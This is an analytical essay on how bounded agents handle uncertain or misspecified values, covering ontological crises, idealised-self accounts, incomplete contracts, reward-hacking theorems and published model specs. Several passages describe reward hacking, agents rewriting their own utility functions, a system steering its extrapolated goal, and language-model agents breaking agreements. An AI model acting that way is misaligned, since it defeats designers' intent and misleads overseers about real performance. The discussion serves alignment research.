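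One way to define the missing counterfactual is to add the false statement about the digit to the axioms of arithmetic and see what short proofs then imply about the agent's choice. These axioms also imply a contradiction, but perhaps only through a much longer proof. The result would then depend on how long the proofs are, and the method fails if the contradiction is easy to find. For example, it is hard to say what an agent would do if 0 were odd, and few people would pay $100 because they might once have been unsure whether 0 is even.

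An agent that honours earlier policies must also decide which earlier self to follow. Demski and Garrabrant point out that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. A bounded agent thinks of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self did not know enough to make all its decisions. The case for paying seems strongest when the agent considered the offer before it knew the digit, and when it is clear how the predictor works out what the agent would have done.

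An agent that honours its earlier policy can still use what it computes. Suppose it must choose between a payoff equal to a binary digit of π and a sure payoff of 0.6. If it has not yet computed the digit, its best policy is to compute it and act on the result, provided that computing it reduces the payoff by less than 0.2. Honouring the earlier policy and choosing afresh after the computation lead to different choices only when the payoff for one value of a digit depends on what the agent would have done if the digit had been different.

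## When an agent does not know what its own values imply

In the decisions described so far, the agent knew how good each outcome was and was unsure only which outcome its choice would bring about. Real values are often harder to apply, and an agent may know exactly what will happen but be unable to work out how good the outcome is.

### Tables and definitions

A utility function is like a table with a row for each possible outcome, and standard decision theory assumes that the agent can look up any row. The table for the umbrella decision has four rows. If outcomes can differ in 300 yes-or-no respects, the table has 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could write that table down, so anyone stating a utility function for the real world has to give a definition instead. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives an extreme example,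 in which the speaker defines the utility of a world as how good they would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection, and admits to not knowing what this function is.

Suppose a collector values a chess position at 1 if White can force a win from it, and at 0 otherwise. This definition and the rules of chess determine the value of every position. A dealer offers the collector a choice of two positions, and the collector can see every piece in both. The collector has no empirical uncertainty, but still doesn't know which position is worth more. A logically omniscient collector would know at once, so it wouldn't matter whether its utility function was given as a table of values or as a definition.

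A bounded agent can treat its own utilities as unknown quantities. Write P(w | a) for its credence that act a leads to outcome w, and P(U(w) = v) for its credence that the definition gives w the value v. If these two uncertainties are unrelated, the expected utility of a is

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × v × P(U(w) = v), summed over all outcomes w and values v.

A collector with a credence of 0.6 that the first position is winning and 0.3 that the second is winning should take the first. One could also describe the outcome as "owning a winning position", which has a known utility of 1, and say that the collector is unsure which outcome each choice leads to. Each choice has the same expected utility under either description, and improving the credences still requires analysing the positions.

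### Values that take too long to compute

An agent can often choose well without computing its utility function. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, observes that the agent only needs to know how its utility changes with the things its actions influence. Suppose someone's utility is the sum of the welfare of eight billion people. If a choice affects only two of them, the other terms are the same for every option and cancel out. So a person can care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet or think about, and still decide sensibly what to cook for a friend.

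The shortcut fails for choices with wide effects, such as passing a law, because too many terms change. Whether it works also depends on the form of the value. Someone who cares about equality can't evaluate a pay rise for one person without knowing how well off other people are. In such cases the agent has to estimate, and it must decide how much effort to put into the estimate, as with any demanding calculation.

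### Concepts missing from the agent's model

Computing power alone would not help an agent whose goal refers to things missing from its model of the world. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, imagine scoring a machine by how much diamond its environment contains, where "diamond" means a certain arrangement of atoms. The model of that environment may be a program that predicts observations well but has no part labelled "atom". To apply the score, somebody has to find the atoms in the program. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing. The problem is even harder if the program models quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic.

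A designer who expects the machine to learn its own model can't identify the atoms in advance. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, therefore proposes writing specifications that will match the right objects once the agent has learned its model. The utility function then includes a search for those objects, and the designer has to trust that the search will find the intended ones.

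*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that changes its model of the world after receiving its goal. The agent has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the motion of atoms. When it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and its goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. One way to avoid it is to define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, since the range of possible readings stays the same. But the agent's builders want a warm room, and the readings are only a proxy for that.

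De Blanc's method translates each state of the new model into a set of probabilities over the states of the old one. The utility of the new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A program chooses this translation together with one in the opposite direction, searching for the pair that lets each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible, including what the agent will see.

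In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then learns that there are five. The program matches the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and splits the middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The right-hand square gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, as hoped.

This is an easy case, because the agent can see when it is at an end. If its goal were to stand in the second square from the left, the same translation would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The original goal gives no reason to choose 0.5 over 0 or 1. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

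Wentworth finds the same difficulty in human values. People care about things they infer rather than directly observe, such as whether someone else is happy, and some of these things don't exist. A person may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. Wentworth's pointers problem is to say what in the world, if anything, corresponds to the things in a person's model of the world. A system that uses the person's own model to help them will share that model's mistakes, but a more accurate model may contain nothing that matches what the person values.

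Caring about ghosts can cause a problem even though ghosts don't exist and nobody has to look after them. Suppose that someone's reasons for being honest and working hard all come down to pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. If they stop believing in ghosts, it is unclear what they should value. Even a logically omniscient helper might be unable to say, because the person's beliefs and values may not entail any answer.

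Most everyday values have survived changes in physics. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because people value things like other people and tables, which they do not define in terms of particles. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when a concept is sure to survive in this way. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of measurements, taken in separate parts of a container of gas. Each has a concept that explains all the correlation between the two sets, so the sets are independent once its value is known. Alice can be certain that her concept is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if she could work out her concept's value from either set alone.

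The condition is necessary because Bob might use either set of measurements as his concept. Each set trivially explains the correlation, so Alice's concept has to be recoverable from each set alone. The condition is also sufficient, because a concept that Alice can recover from each set alone consists of information the two sets share, and any concept that explains everything they share must include that information.

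Temperature meets the condition for a gas in equilibrium, since every part has the same temperature and the details of the parts are otherwise independent. An agent with de Blanc's temperature goal might therefore keep it through a change of physics, if the old and new theories agree about the relevant measurements. The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. But it shows only that a translation exists and does not give the agent a practical way to find it. A concept like happiness also seems unlikely to meet the condition. As Wentworth points out, a smiling face may be a grimace, so one often cannot tell from a single observation whether someone is happy.

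### When a principle implies something its holder rejects

Suppose someone believes that a population with greater total welfare is better. Ten billion people with a welfare of 80 each have a total of 800 billion. A trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each, have a total of 1,000 billion, so by this principle the second population is better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion, and many people who find the principle attractive reject the conclusion.

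On one view, people who say they value total welfare are bound by whatever that principle implies, because accepting its implications is part of valuing total welfare. If a conclusion surprises them, that shows only that they had not thought the principle through, just as a mathematician who accepts some axioms can be surprised by a theorem that follows from them. The best argument for this view is that principles could not otherwise correct prejudices. Many men who believed that all people had equal rights were unwilling to let women vote, and it would have been a mistake for them to narrow the principle so that they could keep opposing women's suffrage.

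On the other view, the principle was an attempt to summarise many judgements, and the new case shows that the summary was wrong. Nelson Goodman described reasoning about logic in this way in the 1950s. People give up a rule if it permits an inference they are unwilling to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls later applied the idea to ethics, using the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which a person's principles and considered judgements agree after such adjustments. One objection is that people who start with different judgements, or meet the cases in a different order, may reach different equilibria.

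Logic can't settle which of these views is right, because it shows only that a person cannot consistently keep both the principle and the contrary verdict. A logically omniscient person would notice the conflict immediately and still have to decide which to give up. The decision should probably depend on why they held the principle. If they adopted it because it fitted the cases they had considered, a case that it doesn't fit is a reason to change it. People who write down an objective for a machine have usually chosen it in this way. But a machine that only maximises the written formula has no other judgements to weigh against it, so it will treat every implication as binding.

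Elga and Rayo offer a way to describe people who have not yet noticed such a conflict. In a fuller version of their table, each row pairs credences with values. A person might favour greater total welfare in the row for discussing principles, and the smaller, happier population in the row for comparing the two populations directly. This explains how someone can act sensibly in each situation while holding values that conflict. However, the table does not determine which values should prevail when both situations arise together. Watson could use the truth tables for "and" and "or" to work out what to correct when he brought his credences together, but there may be no comparable standard for values.

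### Learning a value and changing it

An agent that is unsure what it values can give credences to several candidate utility functions. Suppose there are two, u₁ and u₂. After seeing evidence e, it evaluates an act a by

V(a) = P(u₁ | e) × E[u₁ | a, e] + P(u₂ | e) × E[u₂ | a, e],

where E stands for the expected value. The evidence changes the weights, but u₁ and u₂ remain the same. This is learning about a fixed utility function. An agent changes its utility function if it stops using u₁ and starts using something else, whatever the evidence says about u₁.

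*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes agents that judge the future by their current utility function from agents that judge it by whichever function they will have at the time. For example, a robot whose utility is the number of trees it plants can either plant ten trees, or plant none and rewrite its utility function so that every outcome scores 100. By its current function, planting scores 10 and rewriting scores 0. If it uses the function it would have afterwards, planting still scores 10 but rewriting scores 100. An agent of the second kind, which the paper calls hedonistic, therefore has a reason to rewrite its goal.

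When an agent learns, its present credence must also equal the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Changes of value need not obey this rule. If the agent's credence in u₁ is 0.5, a test might raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2 with equal probability. But if the agent expects a week with a skilful salesman to raise its credence to 0.9 whatever the truth is, it should not count that week as learning. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) discusses agents that can shift their evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. An agent that does this is choosing what it will believe about its values, though it appears to be learning about them.

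A bounded agent may be unable to apply this rule to its own reasoning. Someone who values total welfare might read a fifty-step argument and become convinced that equality matters too. She may have learned what her original values implied, or a subtle mistake in the argument may have led her to adopt new ones. To find out which, she would have to work out what her original values implied, but she read the argument because she couldn't do that herself. In both cases she would remember starting with one opinion, finding each step convincing and ending with another.

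Sometimes there may be no fact about what an agent's values imply. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes people who work at acquiring a value, for instance by struggling to stay interested in a hobby that will later come naturally to them. They are trying to get something right without yet knowing what would count as getting it right. Their later values don't simply follow from their earlier ones, but aren't chosen arbitrarily either.

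### Asking an idealised self

Some philosophers define a person's good as what a better-informed version of that person would want. Bernard Williams gave the example of someone who wants to drink from a bottle they believe contains gin, but would not want to if they knew it contained petrol. Full-information accounts, such as those of Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, imagine the person knowing all the relevant facts and making no mistakes in reasoning. These accounts therefore make logical omniscience part of the definition of a person's good.

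David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single person could have all the information required. To compare possible lives, the idealised self would have to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives involve not knowing about the alternatives. Someone who has lived in several big cities can't find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never known anything else. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that anyone able to absorb so much information would differ greatly from the actual person in character and abilities, so the actual person might have no reason to accept the idealised self's advice.

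David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why the idealised self should have any authority. People prefer an accurate watch because there is a correct time for it to show. But if a person's good is whatever their idealised self would want, there is no independent fact for the idealised self to get right. Sobel replied in 2009 that better information gives people a truer idea of the options they are reacting to. That seems a good answer in the petrol case, where the person lacks one fact. It is less convincing for someone who would have to experience thousands of lives, since that could change what they want as well as what they know.

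Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that people cannot forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and that they have to create themselves, often now. This fits the difficulty about reflective equilibrium. If different ways of informing a person would produce selves with different values, the person has to choose between them before becoming ideal.

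In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for all of humanity, called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown wiser together, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. In a simple case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so he would want box B if he knew. Predicting what billions of people would want after a long period of growth is far harder, and Yudkowsky recognised that the result might be unpredictable or contradictory. The proposal leaves the problem to an enormous computation that it does not fully specify.

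Nick Bostrom calls goals of this kind indirect normativity. Soares and Fallenstein describe one form of it, in which the system works out what its operators would conclude with more information and more time to think. They say the difficulties here are still largely philosophical. Christiano (2012) did attempt a precise definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a system pursued it without restrictions.

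The definition starts with a record of how a person responds to various inputs, and models the person as the simplest program that reproduces those responses. This model is then hypothetically given an extremely powerful computer and as long as it needs to think. The number it finally outputs is the utility that the AI system has to maximise.

The simplest program might match the recorded responses but behave quite unlike the person in such a strange situation, or its answer might depend on how the question was put. The model could also use its computer to predict what the AI system will do. The system's choices might then influence the number, which would give the system a reason to act so that the model accepts an easily achieved goal. A defender can reply that a sensible person in the model's position would avoid looking at the AI system.

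Nobody could run this computation, so a bounded agent still has to guess its output, but the definition specifies which computation the guesses are about. The agent's uncertainty about its utilities is then like uncertainty about a remote digit of π, and the agent can reason about the output without computing it. For example, it could be fairly confident that almost anyone would, after long reflection, object to human extinction. Full-information accounts and coherent extrapolated volition do not specify a computation, because they leave open how the idealisation should go. If the output of Christiano's process horrified the people it was supposed to represent, they would still have to decide whether to accept the output or reject the definition.

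### Acting on a guess about the ideal verdict

Suppose a town council has to decide whether to drain a marsh and build houses on it, which is option A, or to leave it alone, which is option B. The council wants to do what its members would favour after ideal reflection, and has a credence of 0.7 that this is A. If they would favour A, draining the marsh is better than leaving it by 10 units. If they would favour B, perhaps because they would come to care much more about the wildlife, draining it is worse by 40 units. Taking the value of leaving the marsh alone as zero gives:

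| | Reflection favours A (0.7) | Reflection favours B (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drain the marsh | 10 | −40 | −5 |
| B: leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The council should leave the marsh alone, although it thinks ideal reflection would probably favour draining it. At a credence of 0.7, draining is the better choice only if the possible loss is less than 7/3 of the possible gain. With these stakes, the council would need a credence above 0.8. If it could postpone the decision and think further, it would have another reason not to drain the marsh yet, since restoring it later might be impossible.

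The calculation assumes that the gain of 10 and the loss of 40 are on the same scale, but they are the judgements of two possible idealised councils with different values, and there may be no common unit. If a unit for the council that favours A were worth ten of the other's, the expected value of draining the marsh would be 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 40, or 58, and the council should drain it. An idealised judge who only ranked the options would therefore not give a bounded agent enough to act on, because the agent also needs to know how much better one option is than the other.

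## What designers cannot foresee about an objective

The council had only two options to compare, but someone who writes an objective for an AI system is in effect rating every outcome the system might cause, and can think of only a small fraction of them.

Suppose outcomes differ in 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether the floor is clean and whether a window is broken. A designer who reviewed one of the 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible outcomes every second, without a break, would need 34 years. With 40 features, the review would take almost 35,000 years. Designers therefore judge an objective on the cases that come to mind. An optimiser, meaning any process that looks for high scores, searches the outcomes they didn't consider.

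Checking outcomes at random offers little protection against errors in an objective. Suppose there are about 1.07 billion possible outcomes and the objective badly overrates one in a million, or about 1,070 of them. A designer who checks 1,000 outcomes at random has only a 0.1% chance of seeing an overrated one. An optimiser is far more likely to end up at one, because it searches for the highest scores and overrated outcomes have inflated scores.

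The optimiser is bounded too, so it may not find the flaw in the objective at first. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which a system's score and its real performance rose together until real performance collapsed while the score kept rising. Good behaviour from a weak optimiser is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one will behave well.

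### Why designers overlook outcomes

Sometimes designers could have worked out the bad outcome from what they already knew. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system scored highly by circling round targets and never finished the race (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*). The game followed fixed rules, so anyone who knew how the targets gave points could in principle have predicted this, but nobody did.

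In other cases the designers lack a fact. Skalse and colleagues mention an experiment from 2002 in which a search modelled on evolution was supposed to produce a circuit with its own oscillator. One circuit instead picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers. Nobody could have predicted this from circuit theory without knowing what signals were in the room. The engineers presumably knew that computers emit radio waves, so the two causes can overlap.

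Designers may also have no settled view of whether an outcome is good. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, imagines a medical system instructed to minimise harm that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and treating one with severe injuries. Even a perfect forecast of what would happen to all six would not settle the choice. People say a system is gaming its objective only when they agree that the designer wanted something else, so this case is not gaming, and it is hard to see how any case with this cause could be.

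A logically omniscient designer would have foreseen the circling boat. She would not have known about the radio signals, but she could have required the circuit to generate its own signal, which would have been the right rule whether or not other signals were present. A bounded designer can't account for every possible fact in this way, so she has to guess which ones will matter. Logical omniscience would help least with the six patients because, as with the repugnant conclusion, it would show the designer how her principles conflict but not which to give up.

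### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an objective to a contract. An ideal contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every situation, and economists have long accepted that people can hardly ever write one. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for such gaps with reasons why designers misspecify rewards. Logical omniscience would remove only some of them:

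| Why contracts have gaps | The parallel for rewards | Would logical omniscience help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Designers overlook side effects | Yes |
| Thinking and drafting take effort | Design and engineering take effort | With the thinking |
| Courts cannot verify some conditions | Nobody knows how to train a system on some rewards | Partly |
| The parties expect to learn more and renegotiate | Designers expect to revise the reward | No, if what they learn is empirical |

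Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then ask why people manage so well with incomplete contracts. If a robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room and a vase appears in its path, it will knock the vase over. A human worker with the same contract will walk round it, because the contract has implied terms. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the objective. They doubt that a general rule such as "change as little as possible" could replace these norms, because the boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need. This is an argument from analogy and doesn't prove that every reward must be incomplete.

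The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than paying them a bonus for test scores. The bonus draws effort away from everything it leaves out, such as creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure than test scores. Their example suggests that adding a correct term to an incomplete objective can make the objective worse.

The law fills gaps in a human agent's instructions with rules about what authority the agent can reasonably infer, backed by penalties for misbehaviour. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes these rules but warns that a software agent is not the same as a human one. Designers also cannot yet rely on AI systems to write the missing terms. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language-model agents that negotiated contracts with one another in ordinary language. The agents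 left out contingencies they could have expressed, and their contracts were worth less than those of a simple negotiator that made concessions according to a fixed strategy.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

One might hope that an incomplete objective is still safe if whatever it does include is right. Skalse and colleagues tested this idea mathematically. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. Let J₁ use the true reward and J₂ a proxy, the reward that the designer actually wrote down. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

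J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, while their true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot definitely cleans or definitely doesn't clean each room. Leaving out the kitchen can then make two options with different true values tie, but it can't reverse their order.

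This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else. Its proxy score and true value then both average 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1, so the coin toss scores higher on the proxy even though its true value is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the robot can vary its probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. One can picture the policies as points on a map and each reward as a sloping plane above it. Unless both planes slope in exactly the same direction, some direction on the map leads up one plane and down the other. This remains true among policies that score well on the proxy, because they still cover an area of the map.

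Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and is not constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which fails if the policies all lie on a single line when plotted by their discounted state-action visit counts. In that case, any two rewards that are not constant across these policies either agree about every pair of policies or disagree about every pair. Even the corrected theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and a designer would still have to find it.

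The impossibility result shows only that a bad switch exists, not that training will make it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, even though the robot's failure to find that policy is no cause for concern. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it would be under some ordinary policy, such as typical human driving. To prevent hacking in this sense, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system to do well on the worst true reward that is still sufficiently correlated with the proxy, and reports better worst-case results in five test environments.

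Even a perfect reward would not be enough for a bounded system, because it must also predict the results of its actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result about predictions. If policies can vary freely and an approximate world model doesn't rank them exactly as the true model does, then some policy looks better than another in the approximate model but is worse in reality. The exception is when either model rates all policies equally.

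### Values that no ranking satisfies

These results assume that a true reward exists. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) doubts this for decisions that affect how many people will live and how well. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, the simplest of which combines four attractive principles. The argument starts with a million people who each have a welfare of 100.

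1. Raise all of them to 101 and add a vast number of people at 1, whose lives are just worth living. Making everyone better off and adding worthwhile lives does not make things worse.
2. Now give the same total number of people a welfare of 2 each. If enough people were at 1, this is at least as good, because it removes the inequality and helps nearly everyone.
3. Raise them all to 3. This is better, since everyone gains.
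4. But the original million, with their excellent lives, are at least as good as any number of people at 3.

The population at 3 is therefore better than the original million, but the original million are also at least as good as the population at 3, so no consistent ranking can satisfy all four principles. Eckersley points out that learning values from people's judgements doesn't avoid the problem if the system then turns them into a single complete ranking.

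Eckersley suggests leaving some comparisons undecided, and proves that at least two must stay undecided. If only step 4 were undecided, the other three steps would together imply that the population at 3 is better, which would decide step 4. Alternatively, a system could give credences to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each principle must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n steps, at least one probability must be 1/n or more.

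One could instead reject a principle, as philosophers who accept the repugnant conclusion do. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so widely. That seems right for a system that sets health policy, but many objectives don't involve that choice. He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to disempower others.

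Young makes a broader claim, that no specification can completely capture harm. Let H(O) be the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an outcome is harmful, and I(O; S) the amount of that uncertainty that specification S removes. Young's theorem states that I(O; S) < H(O) whenever harm is defined outside the specification. The proof is only a sketch, and it assumes that whatever is outside the specification contains information that the specification lacks. This is not true in general, since a photocopy is separate from the original and can still contain every word of it. Young's better argument is that people mean different things by "harm". If half of a hospital's staff count emotional distress as harm and half do not, no single rule can match both opinions.

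### The cost of reaching agreement

Designers who do know what they value still have to convey it. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication this takes, using four quantities:

- M is the number of tasks, each with its own objective, such as honesty or privacy. An objective gives every possible state of its task a score from 0 to 1.
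- N is the number of agents, counting both people and AI systems.
- ε is the largest acceptable gap between two agents' expected scores.
- δ is the acceptable probability that a gap is larger than ε.

The agents start with different credences about the states. They exchange messages, rule out states and update their expectations. They have reached agreement when, for every task and every pair of agents, the gap between their expectations is at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

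Nayebi proves that in some cases no method of communication can achieve this with fewer than about

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits,

ignoring a constant factor. The formula makes intuitive sense. Stating a number between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth takes about ten bits, the agents may have to do this for every task, and the number of pairs grows roughly as N². With five objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of a thousandth, the formula gives 5,000 bits, about as much as a hundred words of text. The cost becomes serious when there are very many objectives. If each of the 1.07 billion outcomes needed its own, one person and one AI system would have to exchange about 43 billion bits. At one yes-or-no answer a second, that would take the person some 1,360 years.

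Two further lower bounds apply to narrower classes of methods. If the agents' credences must end up no further apart than they began, the minimum rises to about M × N² × (ν + log(1/ε)), where ν is the distance between their initial credences. If the agents first establish shared credences in a particular way, using messages that each shift the evidence only gradually, the minimum is about M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), where D is the number of states in a task. Nayebi also shows that rational agents with unlimited computing power can always agree within about M × N² × D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. This number grows in proportion to D, which doubles with every yes-or-no feature.

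Bounded agents have to estimate one another's expectations by sampling. Nayebi proves that they too eventually agree, but his upper bound on how long his method takes grows exponentially with D. In one example, two agents with the same initial credences have a single task and very loose tolerances of ½, but must also be hard to tell apart from perfect reasoners. The bound for them is a number of steps with about 19 trillion zeros. This is an upper bound for one method, so agreement may not have to take that long.

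Nayebi proves a lower bound on the number of samples that sampling methods of this kind need. If two agents' credences differ only over something with a probability of about e⁻ᴰ, they may need about eᴰ samples to account for it. Something so improbable hardly affects the expected value of a score between 0 and 1, so the result matters mainly for objectives that give rare disasters special weight. Nayebi's framework can represent such objectives.

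Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable when there are very many states, and that developers should agree on a few values and concentrate on the situations where safety matters most. The advice is sensible, but the claim of inevitability is too strong, because the lower bounds show only that hard cases exist, and the objectives people care about may have more structure. If an outcome's score is the sum of what its 30 features contribute, 30 numbers determine all 1.07 billion scores. Agreement between every pair of agents may also be unnecessary. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi notes that people often don't mind whether AI systems agree with each other. With one person and nine systems, requiring only that each system agree with the person reduces the number of pairs from 45 to 9.

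The framework in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) assumes cooperative agents who update their credences rationally and know what kinds of information the others have. Nayebi defends these assumptions as a best case, since whatever is hard for such agents should be at least as hard for real ones. He answers the objection that people disagree all the time without catastrophe by arguing that making a sandwich requires much less agreement than running a nuclear power plant. A more serious limitation is that a designer and a system can agree perfectly on a score that the designer would reject after working out what it implies.

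### Checking the finished system

No test for bad behaviour can give the right answer for every program, so designers who leave the objective imperfect cannot rely on a general test to catch bad behaviour in the finished system. This limit follows from a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953, which applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack.

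Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever outputs a certain harmful command. For any program and input, we could write a new program that runs the original on that input, discards its output, and then outputs the command. The new program outputs the command exactly when the original halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

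*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the theorem to AI by treating alignment as a property of the outputs a model gives for its inputs. However, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem does not rule out deciding whether a particular program has the property. A program that can only print "yes" never outputs the harmful command, and engineers can choose to build programs they can prove things about. Nayebi adds that an efficient randomised procedure can verify safety over any fixed, finite number of steps. If a model has inputs of limited length and a fixed running time, engineers could in principle try every input. In practice there are too many inputs to try, just as there were too many outcomes for the designer to consider.

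### Whether capable systems need such exact goals

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone alive tumours, because that is the fastest way to run its trials. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that nobody would have to give a capable system its goals in such a crude form, because language models already understand instructions and morality well enough to know what such a request leaves out. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it listed sensible strategies. When asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

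Thorstad argues similarly about systems that learn the wrong goal in training. One simple agent, trained to open chests with keys, went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. A model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make that mistake. He accepts that some errors of both kinds will occur, but sees no evidence that they will be bad enough to make a system disempower humanity.

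This is a good reply to Russell's example, and it fits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's hope for a system that can supply the implied terms itself. A model that understands why people value vases doesn't need a rule about them. But a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of what it will do, especially after further training to maximise a score. In the 2026 contracting experiments, language-model agents broke agreements when doing so benefited them.

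Thorstad also describes the terrible plan and asks only for a verdict on it, when the hardest part is thinking of the plan in the first place. The designers of the boat race would have given the right verdict on a boat that circles forever if anyone had asked them, but they failed because they never thought of it. A capable model can consider many more possibilities than they could, and may well find most of the ones that matter, but it cannot check everything an instruction permits. In a case like the six patients, the designers have not made up their minds, so even a perfect understanding of them would not give the model an answer.

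## Written specifications and the inferences language models miss

Companies that build language models now describe in ordinary prose how they want the models to behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic has one it calls a constitution. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

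A sentence such as "act with care" has no effect on a model until someone uses it to train the model. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce artificial training examples and to rank a model's responses. The constitution is therefore an objective, though a much looser one than a reward formula. Its writers are bounded designers who cannot work out what it implies for every request users will send.

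### Instructions for unforeseen cases

OpenAI's latest Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation. The model should grasp what people want instead of following their instructions word for word. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and a model that deletes all the files. Deleting them fits one reading of the instruction, since an empty desktop is clean, but hardly any user would want it.

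OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment where their instructions do not explicitly address a situation. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main passage on such situations in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI thinks a model that only follows instructions literally fails where people need it most, in cases nobody fully anticipated, but that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from them. OpenAI therefore wants GPT to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences, and to mention these when appropriate. For example, GPT can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it on reflection. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user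 has already made.

OpenAI treats the prediction only as a reason to ask, which gives the idealised self a much smaller role than it has in full-information accounts. That seems wise while such predictions are unreliable, but it requires somebody to be there to answer, so an agent working overnight has to guess or stop.
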